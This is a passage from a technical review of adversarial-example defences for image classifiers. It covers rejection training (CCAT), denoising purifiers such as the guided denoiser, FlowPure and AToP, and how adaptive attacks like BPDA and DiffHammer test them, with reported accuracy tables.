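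Stutz and colleagues also tested attacks with different limits on the perturbation. An L2 attack limits the square root of the summed squared changes, an L1 attack limits the sum of the absolute changes, and an L0 attack limits how many pixels may change. A border attack can change a frame two or three pixels wide. The last attack modifies random noise, instead of a real image, to make the model give a confident answer. Each cell gives the result for half-clean adversarial training, then for CCAT.

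| Attack | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 81.5% / 0.3% | 99.4% / 29.0% | 98.4% / 52.2% |
| L1 | 24.6% / 1.8% | 99.5% / 31.7% | 98.4% / 58.8% |
| L0 | 23.9% / 14.8% | 73.6% / 3.5% | 74.4% / 23.0% |
| Border | 73.7% / 0.2% | 33.6% / 3.7% | 78.7% / 66.1% |
| Noise images accepted | 100% / 0% | 86.3% / 0% | 75.0% / 0% |

These gains are broader than those at larger ε, and they include CIFAR-10. An attacker who could choose among all the unseen attacks would still do better than the results in any single row. CCAT's error was 23.9% on MNIST, 61.1% on SVHN and 94.8% on CIFAR-10 when taking the worst case for each image across the larger perturbations, the three norms and the border attack.

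Some error rates are low only because the network rejected images instead of classifying them. CCAT rejected every photograph with added random noise, so its error on them was 0%. Ordinary adversarial training had about 15% error on the CIFAR-10 versions of these images, but it classified most of them correctly.

### Attacks that raise confidence

An attacker who doesn't know about the rejection rule can fail. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, standard PGD changed the predicted label of every image CCAT had classified correctly, yet the error after rejection was 0.2%. PGD lowers the probability of the correct class, which leads to images where the network assigns low confidence to every class, and the rule rejects those images.

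To simulate an attacker who knows the whole defence, Stutz and colleagues used the same objective as the attacks in training, which is to raise the probability of a wrong class. They added momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, and backtracking, which cancels any step that doesn't improve the objective and shortens the following ones. They ran up to 1,000 steps from the clean image and from ten random starts. Most of their attacks without access to the network's gradients also tried to raise the network's confidence in a wrong class.

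CCAT's measured robustness depended heavily on these details. The table shows error after rejection on SVHN at ε = 0.03 for single runs of the attack.

| Attack run | Ordinary adversarial | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| 300 steps, no backtracking | 38.1% | 2.6% |
| 40 steps | 38.4% | 4.0% |
| 200 steps | 46.2% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 steps | 49.9% | 22.8% |
| 2,000 steps | 50.1% | 23.3% |
| 2,000 steps, random start | 51.8% | 5.2% |

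The runs without a random start began at the clean image, and the 300-step run used momentum. Stopping at 200 steps would have given an error of 5% for CCAT. The error seemed to level off after 1,000 steps, but combining all the attacks and restarts raised it to 39.1%. For ordinary adversarial training, the best single run in that combined test came within 4 points of the worst case.

Stutz and colleagues correctly conclude that CCAT is harder to attack. But this difficulty also makes their test less conclusive, because attacks from different starting points kept finding different failures, a pattern that resembles gradient masking.

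### The 2023 retest

Chen and colleagues retrained CCAT with its original settings and tested each defence with a set of attacks adapted to it. For CCAT and the ordinary networks, they set the threshold to reject 1% of the correctly classified clean images on MNIST and 5% on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Their error measure also counts every clean image that the network rejects. The two perturbation sizes are 0.3 and 0.4 on MNIST, and 8/255 and 16/255 on the other datasets. The consistency check in the last column is their own method.

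| Dataset and perturbation size | Adversarial, with rejection | CCAT | Consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, training size | 8.4% | 16.8% | 3.9% |
| MNIST, larger | 100.0% | 24.5% | 9.6% |
| SVHN, training size | 53.9% | 54.7% | 44.2% |
| SVHN, larger | 88.2% | 94.5% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10, training size | 50.0% | 72.3% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 89.5% | 91.2% | 82.9% |

On SVHN, CCAT's advantage at the larger size disappeared. The original paper reported an error rate of 42.2% at nearly the same size and with the same allowance for rejecting clean images. Counting rejected clean images as errors can explain less than ten percentage points of the increase. Chen and colleagues attribute CCAT's poor results to attacks stronger than PGD with backtracking. They were promoting a rival method and trained each network only once, but apart from the rejected clean images, every error they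 counted is a wrong answer that the network accepted.

The original claim largely held on MNIST, where CCAT had 75.5% accuracy by this measure at a perturbation size of 0.4 and ordinary adversarial training had 0%. CCAT did not have the same success on photographs, so *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) overstates its robustness by describing it as reliably rejecting perturbed inputs. Chen and colleagues tested only attacks that limit the change to each pixel, so the results for L2, L1 and L0 attacks still depend on the original attacks, which proved too weak for larger pixel changes on SVHN.

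The retest also showed that small changes can make CCAT reject an image, a weakness that error after rejection does not measure. An attacker could force a rejection for 99.3% of the MNIST test images with a change of at most 0.02, a fifteenth of the size used in training. For every SVHN and CIFAR-10 test image, an attacker could either get a wrong answer accepted with a change of at most 8/255 or force a rejection with a change of at most 0.4/255.

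The training target makes this likely. The target probability for the correct class drops below a threshold of 0.6 once the perturbation reaches 5.7% of ε, which is less than half a pixel level on SVHN. A network that learned the target perfectly would reject barely altered images that it could easily have classified. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and then needs a person to intervene. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from working could do so by causing such rejections.

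### How far rejection can extend robustness

The consistency check starts from an ordinary adversarially trained classifier. For each input, it runs ten or twenty steps of PGD within a small radius and rejects the input if the label changes. Chen and colleagues justify this rule with a proof that, for two classes, rejection can double the perturbation size a classifier withstands.

Suppose a classifier gives no answer for any image within ε/2 of the boundary between the classes. If it gives a wrong label to an image perturbed by ε, that image lies more than ε/2 inside the wrong class. The point halfway back to the clean image is then also in the wrong class, so the classifier was already vulnerable at ε/2. A classifier that withstands every attack at 8/255 could therefore withstand attacks at 16/255 by giving either the correct label or no answer.

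Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust at ε can be turned into a classifier robust at ε/2. Given an image altered by up to ε/2, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for any input the detector accepts, and uses that input's label. At least one such input exists, because the original clean image is within range. Any input found is within ε of the clean image, so its label is correct if the detector accepts it. The search takes far too much computation to be practical, but the result can be used to check claims about detection. For 12 of 14 published detectors, Tramèr found that the claimed performance implied a classifier far more robust than any known.

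This test would not have flagged CCAT's original SVHN result. An error of 53% at 0.06 implies that a classifier exists with roughly 53% error at 0.03, and ordinary adversarial training already had 57% error there without rejection. Only stronger attacks could show that the claim was wrong.

In practice, rejection falls well short of doubling the ε a classifier can withstand, because the classifier must still accept clean images. If its robust accuracy is 50% at 8/255, about half of the clean images are misclassified or within 8/255 of a decision boundary, and it cannot reject them all. To reject only about 5% of correctly classified clean images on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues used a rejection radius of just 1.4/255. The error at 16/255 was still 82.9%, or 78.1% when they started from a TRADES network.

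## Purifiers trained on attacks against the classifier alone

A defence can try to repair an attacked image with a purifier before an ordinary classifier labels it. The simplest way to train a purifier is to attack the classifier alone and teach the purifier to undo the perturbations. Two purifiers trained this way on perturbations of many sizes gave 69% and 92% accuracy under attacks computed on the classifier alone. When the attacker also took the purifier into account, accuracy fell to 0% and 1%, although the perturbations were no larger.

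Random perturbation sizes serve a different purpose in training a purifier than in adversarial training of a classifier. A classifier that withstands every attack at ε = 16 also withstands those at ε = 4, but the correction a purifier must make depends on the perturbation's size. If it learned to subtract 16 levels from every altered pixel, it would turn an error of 4 levels into an error of 12 in the other direction, and it would damage clean images. The purifier isn't given the perturbation's size and has to estimate it from the image, so its training set needs perturbations ranging from almost zero to the largest expected attack.

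### A denoiser guided by the classifier

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, built a purifier for ImageNet to protect the Inception v3 classifier. It is a U-net, a network that first shrinks the image to a coarse summary and then enlarges it again. Direct connections carry fine detail from each stage of the first half to the matching stage of the second. The network outputs an estimate n of the perturbation, which the program subtracts from the attacked image x′:

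x̂ = x′ − n(x′)

For a clean image, the right estimate is zero. With this design, Inception v3 classified 75.3% of clean images correctly, close to the 76.7% it reached without a purifier. An autoencoder, which has no direct connections and has to rebuild the whole image, lowered clean accuracy to 58.3%.

Those two purifiers were trained to minimize a pixel loss, the average difference between the cleaned image and the original. At ε = 16, the U-net removed about 62% of that difference, yet accuracy was 13.8%, slightly lower than the 14.4% without any purifier. Liao and colleagues compared the classifier's internal values on clean and purified images. They found that the small remaining errors, unlike random noise, grew from layer to layer, and near the output they were almost as large as those from an unpurified adversarial image.

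They therefore measured the error inside the classifier:

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

Here f_l is the classifier's output at layer l, x is the clean image, and the double bars denote the sum of absolute differences. The classifier's weights stay fixed, and the gradient passes back through them to update the denoiser. One version of the guided denoiser compares the outputs of the last convolutional layer, and another compares the logits, which are the class scores that the classifier converts to probabilities. Neither needs labelled images, but a third version does because it uses the ordinary classification loss.

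The logit-guided denoiser removes part of the perturbation and adds changes of its own that push the classifier towards the right answer. Its output contains more pixel noise than the attacked image did.

### Sizes and step counts in the denoiser's training set

Liao and colleagues took 30,000 ImageNet photographs, 30 from each class, and made seven altered versions of each. They drew ε for every version from the whole numbers 1 to 16, all equally likely. The type of attack determined the number of steps:

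- Four versions came from one-step FGSM, computed on Inception v3, on two other networks and on all three together.
- Three versions came from iterative FGSM with 2, 4 and 8 steps, computed on the three networks together.

The perturbation size was random, but the mix of step counts was fixed, with four-sevenths of the images perturbed in a single step. All 210,000 training inputs were perturbed. The logit-guided version lowered clean accuracy by only half a percentage point, so the smallest perturbations were evidently enough to teach the denoiser to leave clean images mostly unchanged.

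The mean ε was 8.5, compared with about 5.8 in the ImageNet recipe of Kurakin and colleagues. One image in four had an ε above 12, and the largest sizes were as common as any others.

The table shows accuracy averaged over FGSM and a four-step attack. The attacker computed the perturbations on either Inception v3, which classifies the purifier's output, or Inception v4, which was not used in training. The ensemble row refers to the method of Tramèr and colleagues, which trains on some adversarial images generated using other networks.

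| Defence | Clean | From v3, ε = 4 | From v3, ε = 16 | From v4, ε = 4 | From v4, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Pixel-guided denoiser | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| Feature-guided denoiser | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Logit-guided denoiser | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
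| Label-guided denoiser | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

The attacks from Inception v4 differed from the training attacks only in the network used to generate them. They used the same two methods, and neither perturbation size tested was above the training maximum of 16. The results show that the denoiser had learned more than the patterns of three particular networks, but the tests did not cover larger perturbations or a much longer search.

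Liao and colleagues also trained a denoiser on 750 classes and tested it on the other 250. At ε = 16, it raised accuracy under attacks computed on Inception v3 from 15.3% to 65.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. A denoiser trained with Inception v3 also protected a residual network, which reached 71.7% accuracy under attacks at ε = 16, compared with 72.9% when the denoiser was trained with the residual network itself.

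A 2017 competition tested the method more broadly, against 91 attacks meant to cause any error and 65 meant to produce a chosen class, submitted by the competing teams. Liao and colleagues entered feature-guided denoisers for four classifiers, two of them adversarially trained, and averaged the classifiers' scores. They came first among 107 teams, with a normalised score of 0.953 against the runner-up's 0.924. They had trained these denoisers on 14 kinds of attack, all at a fixed ε of 16, so the win is not evidence for random sizes. They did not compare fixed and random sizes under the same conditions.

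### The attack through the denoiser

Liao and colleagues call the attacks on Inception v3 white-box, but they acknowledge in a footnote that "oblivious attacks" would be the right term, because the attacker knows the classifier but is unaware of the denoiser. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) tested the published denoiser against an attacker who knows about it. They ran standard PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, as one network. At ε = 4/255, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% and could make the classifier assign any class they chose to every image.

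This attack needed no special technique, because the denoiser is a smooth function without randomness and ordinary software can compute its gradient. The logit-guided denoiser had kept 75.2% accuracy under attacks of the same size against the classifier alone. Those attacks took at most four steps, so the more thorough search in this attack may explain part of the difference, but even at ε = 16 an attack against the classifier alone had left accuracy at 69.2%.

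A purifier can perfectly remove attacks made against the classifier alone and still fail, as a two-pixel example shows. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, a and b, add up to the same total in every clean image. The purifier restores this total by shifting both pixels by the same amount. It leaves every clean image unchanged and removes any attack that shifts both pixels equally, however large the shift. The classifier's score in favour of the correct class starts at 10 and changes by 3 for each intensity level that a changes and by 1 for each level that b changes.

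| Attack at ε = 8 | Change in a | Change in b | Score without purifier | Score with purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the classifier alone | −8 | −8 | −22 | 10 |
| Through the purifier | −8 | +8 | −6 | −6 |

The purifier-blind attack lowers both pixels, because both raise the score, and the purifier undoes the change completely. The gradient through the purifier is +1 for a and −1 for b. An attacker who follows this gradient moves the pixels in opposite directions, which keeps their total the same, so the purifier does nothing. This attack does less damage to an undefended classifier, so attacks on the classifier alone never produce it and the purifier never trains on it.

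Drawing ε at random trains the purifier on large and small perturbations in the directions that fool the classifier, but not in the directions where the purifier fails, so the gap remains. Taking more steps in the training attack would not necessarily add those directions, because the attack is still computed without the purifier.

### Flow matching in FlowPure

*FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) trains a newer purifier with the same basic approach, but removes the perturbation in ten small moves instead of one. The network learns a velocity, which is how fast and in which direction each pixel's value should change at each time t between 0 and 1. The image is the attacked one at t = 0 and should be clean at t = 1.

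The training method, flow matching, uses straight paths between the two images. Each update works as follows:

1. Take a clean image x and draw the settings of an attack.
2. Attack the classifier with those settings to get x′.
3. Draw t uniformly between 0 and 1, and compute the point on the path, x_t = (1 − t)x′ + tx.
4. Give the network x_t and t, and let it predict the velocity v(t, x_t).
5. Update the network to reduce the squared error ‖v(t, x_t) − (x − x′)‖².

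If the image moves along a straight path at constant speed, the correct velocity at every t is the full difference x − x′. (The paper prints this target with the opposite sign, which does not fit its rule for moving the image.) For example, if an attack has raised a pixel from 100 to 108, the correct velocity is −8 throughout, so the pixel should be at 106 when t = 0.25 and 104 when t = 0.5.

To purify an image, the program starts at t = 0 and repeats

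x ← x + 0.1 · v(t, x)

ten times, increasing t by 0.1 each time. The pixel at 108 then moves down by 0.8 levels per step. If the network predicted −5 every time instead of −8, the pixel would end at 103.

The network must estimate the size of the perturbation at t = 0 from the image alone. If every training attack used ε = 8, every training image at t = 0 would carry a perturbation of about that size, and the network would not learn to leave clean images unchanged. Collaert and colleagues therefore consider ε an especially important setting to vary. Including very small perturbations in training keeps the velocities accurate near clean images.

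They trained three versions, the first on ten-step PGD attacks with a step size of 2/255 and ε drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.05 on the 0–1 pixel scale, or 0 to 12.75 levels on the 0–255 scale. The mean ε is about 6.4 levels, about 8% of draws are below one level, and 37% exceed 8 levels. Ten steps of 2 levels can change a pixel by up to 20 levels, which is more than the largest ε, so the number of steps never limits the perturbation size.

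The second version learns from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small perturbation that fools the classifier and measures size by the L2 distance. This attack has no ε to draw. Collaert and colleagues instead drew four settings uniformly:

- the number of steps, from 1 to 50
- the step size, from 0 to 0.2
- the weight on fooling the classifier rather than keeping the perturbation small, from 0 to 2
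- the margin by which the attack tries to make the wrong class win, from 0 to 1

During training, the attack also continued after it had fooled the classifier, which made the perturbations more varied. An attack with few or short steps stays close to the clean image, so choosing the number and size of steps at random varies the size of the perturbation as well as its form.

The third version is trained without attacks, learning instead to remove Gaussian noise, which is random and independent at each pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.3. At test time, the program adds fresh noise to the incoming image and then removes it, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes as well. If the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the image is already a third of the way along the path from noisy to clean, so purification starts at t = 1/3.

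This resembles DiffPure, which *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* introduced. DiffPure also adds noise and removes it, but it uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. Its path back to a clean image is curved, and Collaert and colleagues expected a straight path to give smaller errors in the same number of steps.

Training against the classifier alone also saves computation, because the adversarial images do not change as the purifier learns, so a trainer could generate them all in advance. Collaert and colleagues generated them during training for simplicity, which took 0.60 of the 0.91 seconds per batch with PGD and 5.20 of the 5.52 seconds with Carlini–Wagner.

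### Results under purifier-blind attacks

Collaert and colleagues placed each purifier in front of the same 28-layer classifier. The PGD attack that ignored the purifier took ten steps at ε = 8/255. For purifiers that add random noise, they averaged the figures over ten runs on each image.

| Dataset | Purifier | Clean | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 95.81% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
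| CIFAR-10 | FlowPure, PGD | 96.00% | 92.23% | 91.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | FlowPure, Carlini–Wagner | 95.96% | 87.33% | 94.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | FlowPure, Gaussian (0.2) | 89.25% | 86.06% | 86.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | DiffPure | 88.70% | 85.69% | 86.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 80.73% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | FlowPure, PGD | 80.75% | 52.90% | 66.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | FlowPure, Carlini–Wagner | 80.84% | 28.67% | 75.51% |
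| CIFAR-100 | FlowPure, Gaussian (0.2) | 63.72% | 57.61% | 59.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | DiffPure | 52.90% | 46.85% | 47.69% |

The two versions trained on attacks did not lower clean accuracy on either dataset. Their training included many small perturbations, so this result is consistent with the argument for varying perturbation size. Without a version trained at a fixed size, though, it is unclear how much the variation contributed. The methods that add noise lost 7 to 28 points of clean accuracy because the noise also hides detail that the classifier needs.

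On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the PGD version lost 28 points of accuracy even under the attack used in its training. The Gaussian version, which was trained without adversarial examples, did better on average under that attack.

The test size of 8/255 is well inside the PGD version's training range. Collaert and colleagues varied ε in testing only when they used FlowPure as a detector, which flags an image if the predicted velocity at t = 0 is unusually large. It detected PGD attacks on the classifier alone almost perfectly, and detection improved as the perturbation grew. They did not test purification above the training limit of 0.05 or train a version at a fixed ε, so their experiments do not show whether training on random sizes helps a purifier withstand perturbations larger than those in training.

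Purification may well be harder than detection there. A purifier that never removed more than 12.75 levels from a pixel would leave 3.25 levels of a 16-level perturbation in the harmful direction. An undefended classifier can fail on changes that small. In the 2016 ImageNet experiment, an iterative attack at ε = 2 reduced a standard network's accuracy to 23%.

The version trained on Carlini–Wagner attacks gives some indirect evidence about robustness to stronger attacks, because PGD perturbations are usually larger and more widely spread over the image than the ones it trained on. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 7 points lower under PGD than under Carlini–Wagner, and on CIFAR-100 it was 47 points lower. Because the perturbations differ in both size and pattern, these results don't show how much of the drop is due to size.

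### BPDA and DiffHammer

An adaptive white-box attack needs the gradient of the loss through the purifier. For purifiers that run a network many times, that gradient takes a lot of computation and memory, and it can vanish or explode along the way. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), the shortcut of Athalye and colleagues for preprocessing without a usable gradient, avoids it. With P as the purifier and f as the classifier, the attacker uses

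∇ₓ L(f(P(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = P(x)

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the method assumes purification brings an adversarial image close to clean data. BPDA can still miss a weakness in the purifier. In the two-pixel example, it would use only the classifier's gradient, lower both pixels and fail, although following the true gradient would produce a successful attack.

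Random noise in a purifier creates another difficulty, because each run gives a different gradient. The usual remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages the gradients from many runs. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that averaging can make an attack worse. Suppose half of a purifier's runs fail only when a perturbation is close to +6 and the other half only when it is close to −6. The averaged gradient leads the attack to 0, where no run fails. An attacker who used gradients from only one half could make those runs fail.

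Their attack, DiffHammer, concentrates on runs that the same perturbation can fool:

1. Purify the current image ten times with different random noise, and record the loss and its gradient at the purifier's output each time.
2. Estimate how likely each run is to fail under the perturbation that would fool the most runs.
3. Combine the ten gradients, with more weight on the runs most likely to fail.
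4. Pass the combined gradient back through one representative run of the purifier, and update the image as PGD or AutoAttack would.

Passing one gradient through the purifier, rather than ten, cuts the computation about tenfold. In tests on three diffusion-based purifiers, the attack came close to its best result within 10 to 30 iterations.

A randomised purifier also gives an attacker several chances with the same image. If purification succeeds in 90% of runs, the chance that it succeeds in all of ten independent runs is only 35%. A single failure is enough for an attacker who needs to get past a login once. Wang and colleagues therefore report both the average accuracy over ten runs and the share of images that the classifier gets right in all ten.

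The table gives both figures, in that order, for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. GDMP is a version of DiffPure that keeps the purified image close to the input, and LM adjusts an image to make it more probable under a diffusion model.

| Attack | DiffPure | GDMP | LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 70.7% / 36.7% | 80.6% / 52.0% | 55.3% / 27.5% |
| PGD with averaged gradients | 52.7% / 31.1% | 49.4% / 36.9% | 18.0% / 9.4% |
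| DiffHammer | 42.5% / 22.7% | 41.6% / 27.5% | 16.2% / 8.0% |

All three attacks account for the purifier and use perturbations of the same maximum size, so their results differ because they search for perturbations differently. Relying on BPDA would overestimate GDMP's average accuracy by 39 points. The purifier's gradient matters most. When Wang and colleagues left it out of DiffHammer but kept the weighting of runs, DiffPure's average accuracy rose by 27 points.

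### FlowPure under DiffHammer

Collaert and colleagues ran DiffHammer on FlowPure at ε = 8/255 for 50 steps, with up to three restarts, on random samples of 512 images. The PGD and Carlini–Wagner versions of FlowPure are deterministic, so for them the attack is PGD through the purifier. To save computation, the attack used a five-step copy of the ten-step purification process.

| Purifier | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, all ten runs | CIFAR-100, average |
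|---|---|---|---|
| FlowPure, PGD | 1.17% | 1.17% | 0.38% |
| FlowPure, Carlini–Wagner | 1.11% | 1.11% | 0.26% |
| FlowPure, Gaussian (0.2) | 42.27% | 21.28% | 14.38% |
| DiffPure | 38.88% | 15.56% | 8.86% |

The PGD version's accuracy fell from 92.23% under the attack on the classifier alone to 1.17% under the adaptive attack, at the same perturbation size. The adaptive attack also took more steps, but the ten-step attack on the classifier alone had already reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0.04%. Against an attacker who knows the whole defence, the purifier therefore added about one percentage point of accuracy.

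The Gaussian version did much better. Its average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also higher than the 32.35% of *ADBM* (2024), a diffusion purifier trained on attacks that pass through the purifier. Some of that robustness may be gradient masking, since random noise makes gradients less useful to an attacker. When Wang and colleagues backpropagated each gradient through a separate run of DiffPure instead of one representative run, accuracy fell by a further 3.5 points.

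Adding more noise at test time helped only up to a point. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Noise added | Clean | Purifier-blind PGD | DiffHammer, average | DiffHammer, all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.40% | 88.42% | 17.88% | 7.94% |
| 0.15 | 91.59% | 88.22% | 36.39% | 17.57% |
| 0.2 | 89.22% | 85.99% | 42.27% | 21.28% |
| 0.25 | 86.60% | 83.19% | 43.29% | 21.28% |
| 0.3 | 83.80% | 79.86% | 42.49% | 18.61% |

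The setting with the highest accuracy under purifier-blind PGD had the lowest accuracy under DiffHammer. The ranking of the PGD and Gaussian versions also reverses between the two attacks. Someone choosing a purifier by purifier-blind tests would have picked the one with almost no protection against an attacker who knows about the purifier.

Adversarial training of the classifier gives better protection at this perturbation size. Wang and colleagues cite 60.0% accuracy at 8/255 for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with adversarial weight perturbation and no purifier. When DiffPure purified its inputs, the same classifier averaged 53.7% accuracy under DiffHammer over ten runs and classified 35.6% of images correctly all ten times.

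### The dispute over purifier-blind tests

Collaert and colleagues give most weight to purifier-blind tests. Many deployed systems use classifiers whose weights are public, so an attacker can download the classifier and compute perturbations at leisure. The attacker may have little or no contact with the deployed system and no reason to suspect a purifier. Full access to the classifier also makes the test harder than one in which the attacker knows neither the classifier nor the purifier. Collaert and colleagues accept that adaptive white-box tests are essential for estimating worst-case robustness. But every purifier they tested fell below 45% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on CIFAR-100 in those tests, so they recommend more work on attacks with realistic limits.

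Athalye and Carlini had rejected this kind of test seven years earlier, writing that "security against oblivious attacks is not useful". In earlier work, Carlini had helped define the oblivious attacker as an extremely weak opponent who could expose defences that failed even against weak attacks. Many published defences already pass such a test. Athalye and Carlini argue that a serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place and try to get around it. Even in a black-box test, the attacker may know that a defence exists and lack only its exact parameters. In their experience, defences that fail when the attacker has full access tend to fail in black-box tests too.

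The two sides are partly answering different questions. Purifier-blind accuracy is a fair estimate of protection against perturbations made for a public classifier and reused without checking the target. It gives little information about protection against an attacker who can try an image, see it fail and change the method. The practical case for this measure also depends on keeping the purifier secret, but FlowPure's code is public. An attacker who suspected that FlowPure was in use could train a similar purifier and design perturbations using that copy. Testing FlowPure against perturbations made on a separately trained copy would show how much protection remains when the attacker knows the method but not the weights.

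## Purifiers trained against attacks that pass through them

The guided denoiser and the attack-trained versions of FlowPure failed because their training attacks targeted only the classifier. A trainer can instead attack the purifier and classifier together, so that the purifier learns from the perturbations it fails to remove. The measured gains are modest. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, *ADBM* reports 47.7% accuracy for a diffusion purifier trained this way and 42.2% for one without the extra training. Reported accuracies for some similar purifiers exceed 70%, but they were measured under attacks that work poorly against randomized purifiers.

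With P as the purifier, φ as its weights and f as the classifier, the training objective is

minimise over φ: E₍x,y₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(P(x + δ; φ)), y) ]

This is ordinary adversarial training, except that only the purifier's weights change. Because the best attack depends on φ, the trainer has to recompute the perturbations as the purifier learns. Every attack step also needs a gradient through both networks.

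In the two-pixel example of the previous section, the purifier restored the pixels' total, so the attacker lowered one pixel and raised the other. Training the purifier on that attack helps if attacked images differ detectably from clean ones. If neighbouring pixels in clean images never differ by more than 2 levels, a gap of 16 levels reveals the attack, and the purifier can learn to close the gap. But the purifier can't distinguish the attacked image from a clean one if gaps of 16 levels are common in clean images. The classifier would then have to rely less on the difference between the two pixels.

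*Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* (2019), an early version of the idea, applied iterative adversarial training to an autoencoder placed in front of a pretrained classifier. The autoencoder could also protect other classifiers without further training.

### AToP

In *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned image generators as purifiers. Their main purifier is a generative adversarial network (GAN) that fills in missing parts of an image. It was trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its output from real images.

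Before purification, the program damages the image at random, in the hope of destroying the attacker's changes. Lin and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

- **Hidden patches.** The program hides about a quarter of the image in small squares, each 4 pixels wide on CIFAR-10.
- **Noise and hidden patches.** It first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, then hides patches.
- **Noise and four masks.** It adds noise and hides a different quarter of the image in each of four runs. The final image contains only pixels that the purifier filled in.

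With t as the random transform, g as the purifier and x′ as the attacked image, the fine-tuning loss is

L_total = L_gen(x′) + 0.1 · L(f(g(t(x′))), y)

The first term rewards realistic output that stays close to the purifier's input, which here is the attacked image. The second term is the ordinary classification loss, whose gradient passes through the fixed classifier to the purifier. The purifier may therefore reproduce part of a perturbation, as long as the classifier still gives the right label.

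The noise and the positions of the hidden patches are random in both training and use, but the noise level, patch size and share of hidden pixels are fixed. The training attack is always FGSM, which takes one step (k = 1), and the paper does not state its ε. AToP therefore randomises the damage to the image, but not the size or step count of the attack.

The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning for an 18-layer CIFAR-10 classifier at ε = 8/255. The attacks use BPDA, which skips the purifier's gradient.

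| Transform | Clean | FGSM | 10-step PGD | 1,000-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden patches | 93.4% → 93.4% | 16.6% → 92.0% | 0.0% → 43.6% | 0.0% → 39.5% |
| Noise and hidden patches | 84.2% → 90.0% | 55.1% → 89.8% | 72.3% → 84.8% | 68.0% → 84.4% |
| Noise and four masks | 76.0% → 80.0% | 68.0% → 70.9% | 70.5% → 73.1% | 70.3% → 73.4% |

With hidden patches alone, the fine-tuned purifier was almost perfect against FGSM, the attack it was trained on, but much weaker against PGD. Classifiers trained on one-step attacks show the same pattern because of gradient masking.

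Most of the measured robustness in the other two rows was present before fine-tuning, so the random damage seems to matter more than the adversarial training. But those rows also show a warning sign of gradient masking. Before fine-tuning, with noise and hidden patches, one step of FGSM lowered accuracy more than 1,000 steps of PGD did. The same happened after fine-tuning on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where accuracy was 75.2% under FGSM and 82.0% under 1,000-step PGD. These PGD results therefore overstate robustness.

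Lin and colleagues also ran PGD with an L2 limit of 1, averaging gradients over 20 runs of the purifier. Under 20 steps of this attack, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 63.1% to 68.8% with noise and hidden patches, and from 26.2% to 41.6% with four masks. These tests used far fewer steps than recommended in later evaluations of random purifiers.

Under AutoAttack at 8/255, fine-tuning raised the GAN purifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 59.6% to 72.9%, and an autoencoder's from 44.7% to 59.2%. The gains on CIFAR-100 were smaller, at 4.7 points for the GAN and 1.8 for the autoencoder.

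Lin and colleagues then tested other kinds of attacks on a 50-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, including StAdv, which shifts parts of the image slightly instead of changing pixel values directly. They took the results for adversarially trained classifiers from earlier work.

| Defence | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 1 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on L∞ attacks | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
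| Adversarial training on all three | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |
| AToP | 89.1% | 71.2% | 73.4% | 56.4% |

AToP did much better than the adversarially trained classifiers on attacks absent from their training. But DiffPure, which never trains on adversarial examples, came within 3 points of AToP throughout, so adversarial training of the purifier explains little of AToP's advantage over the classifiers in this comparison.

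The L2 attack is also different in shape rather than larger. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 size of about 1.74, above the test limit of 1. The reported tests include no L∞ attack above 8/255.

### Weak attacks on random purifiers

An attack that averages too few gradients can make little progress against a purifier that adds fresh noise on each run. Suppose the true gradient at a pixel is 1, but the gradient from a single run varies around it with a standard deviation of 5. One run then has the right sign 58% of the time, and an average of 20 runs has it 81% of the time. Ten PGD steps of 2 levels, each based on one run, would move the pixel at most about 3 levels in the harmful direction on average. If each step used an average of 20 runs, the pixel would move close to the limit of 8. Someone who used the single-run attack could mistake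 its lack of progress for robustness.

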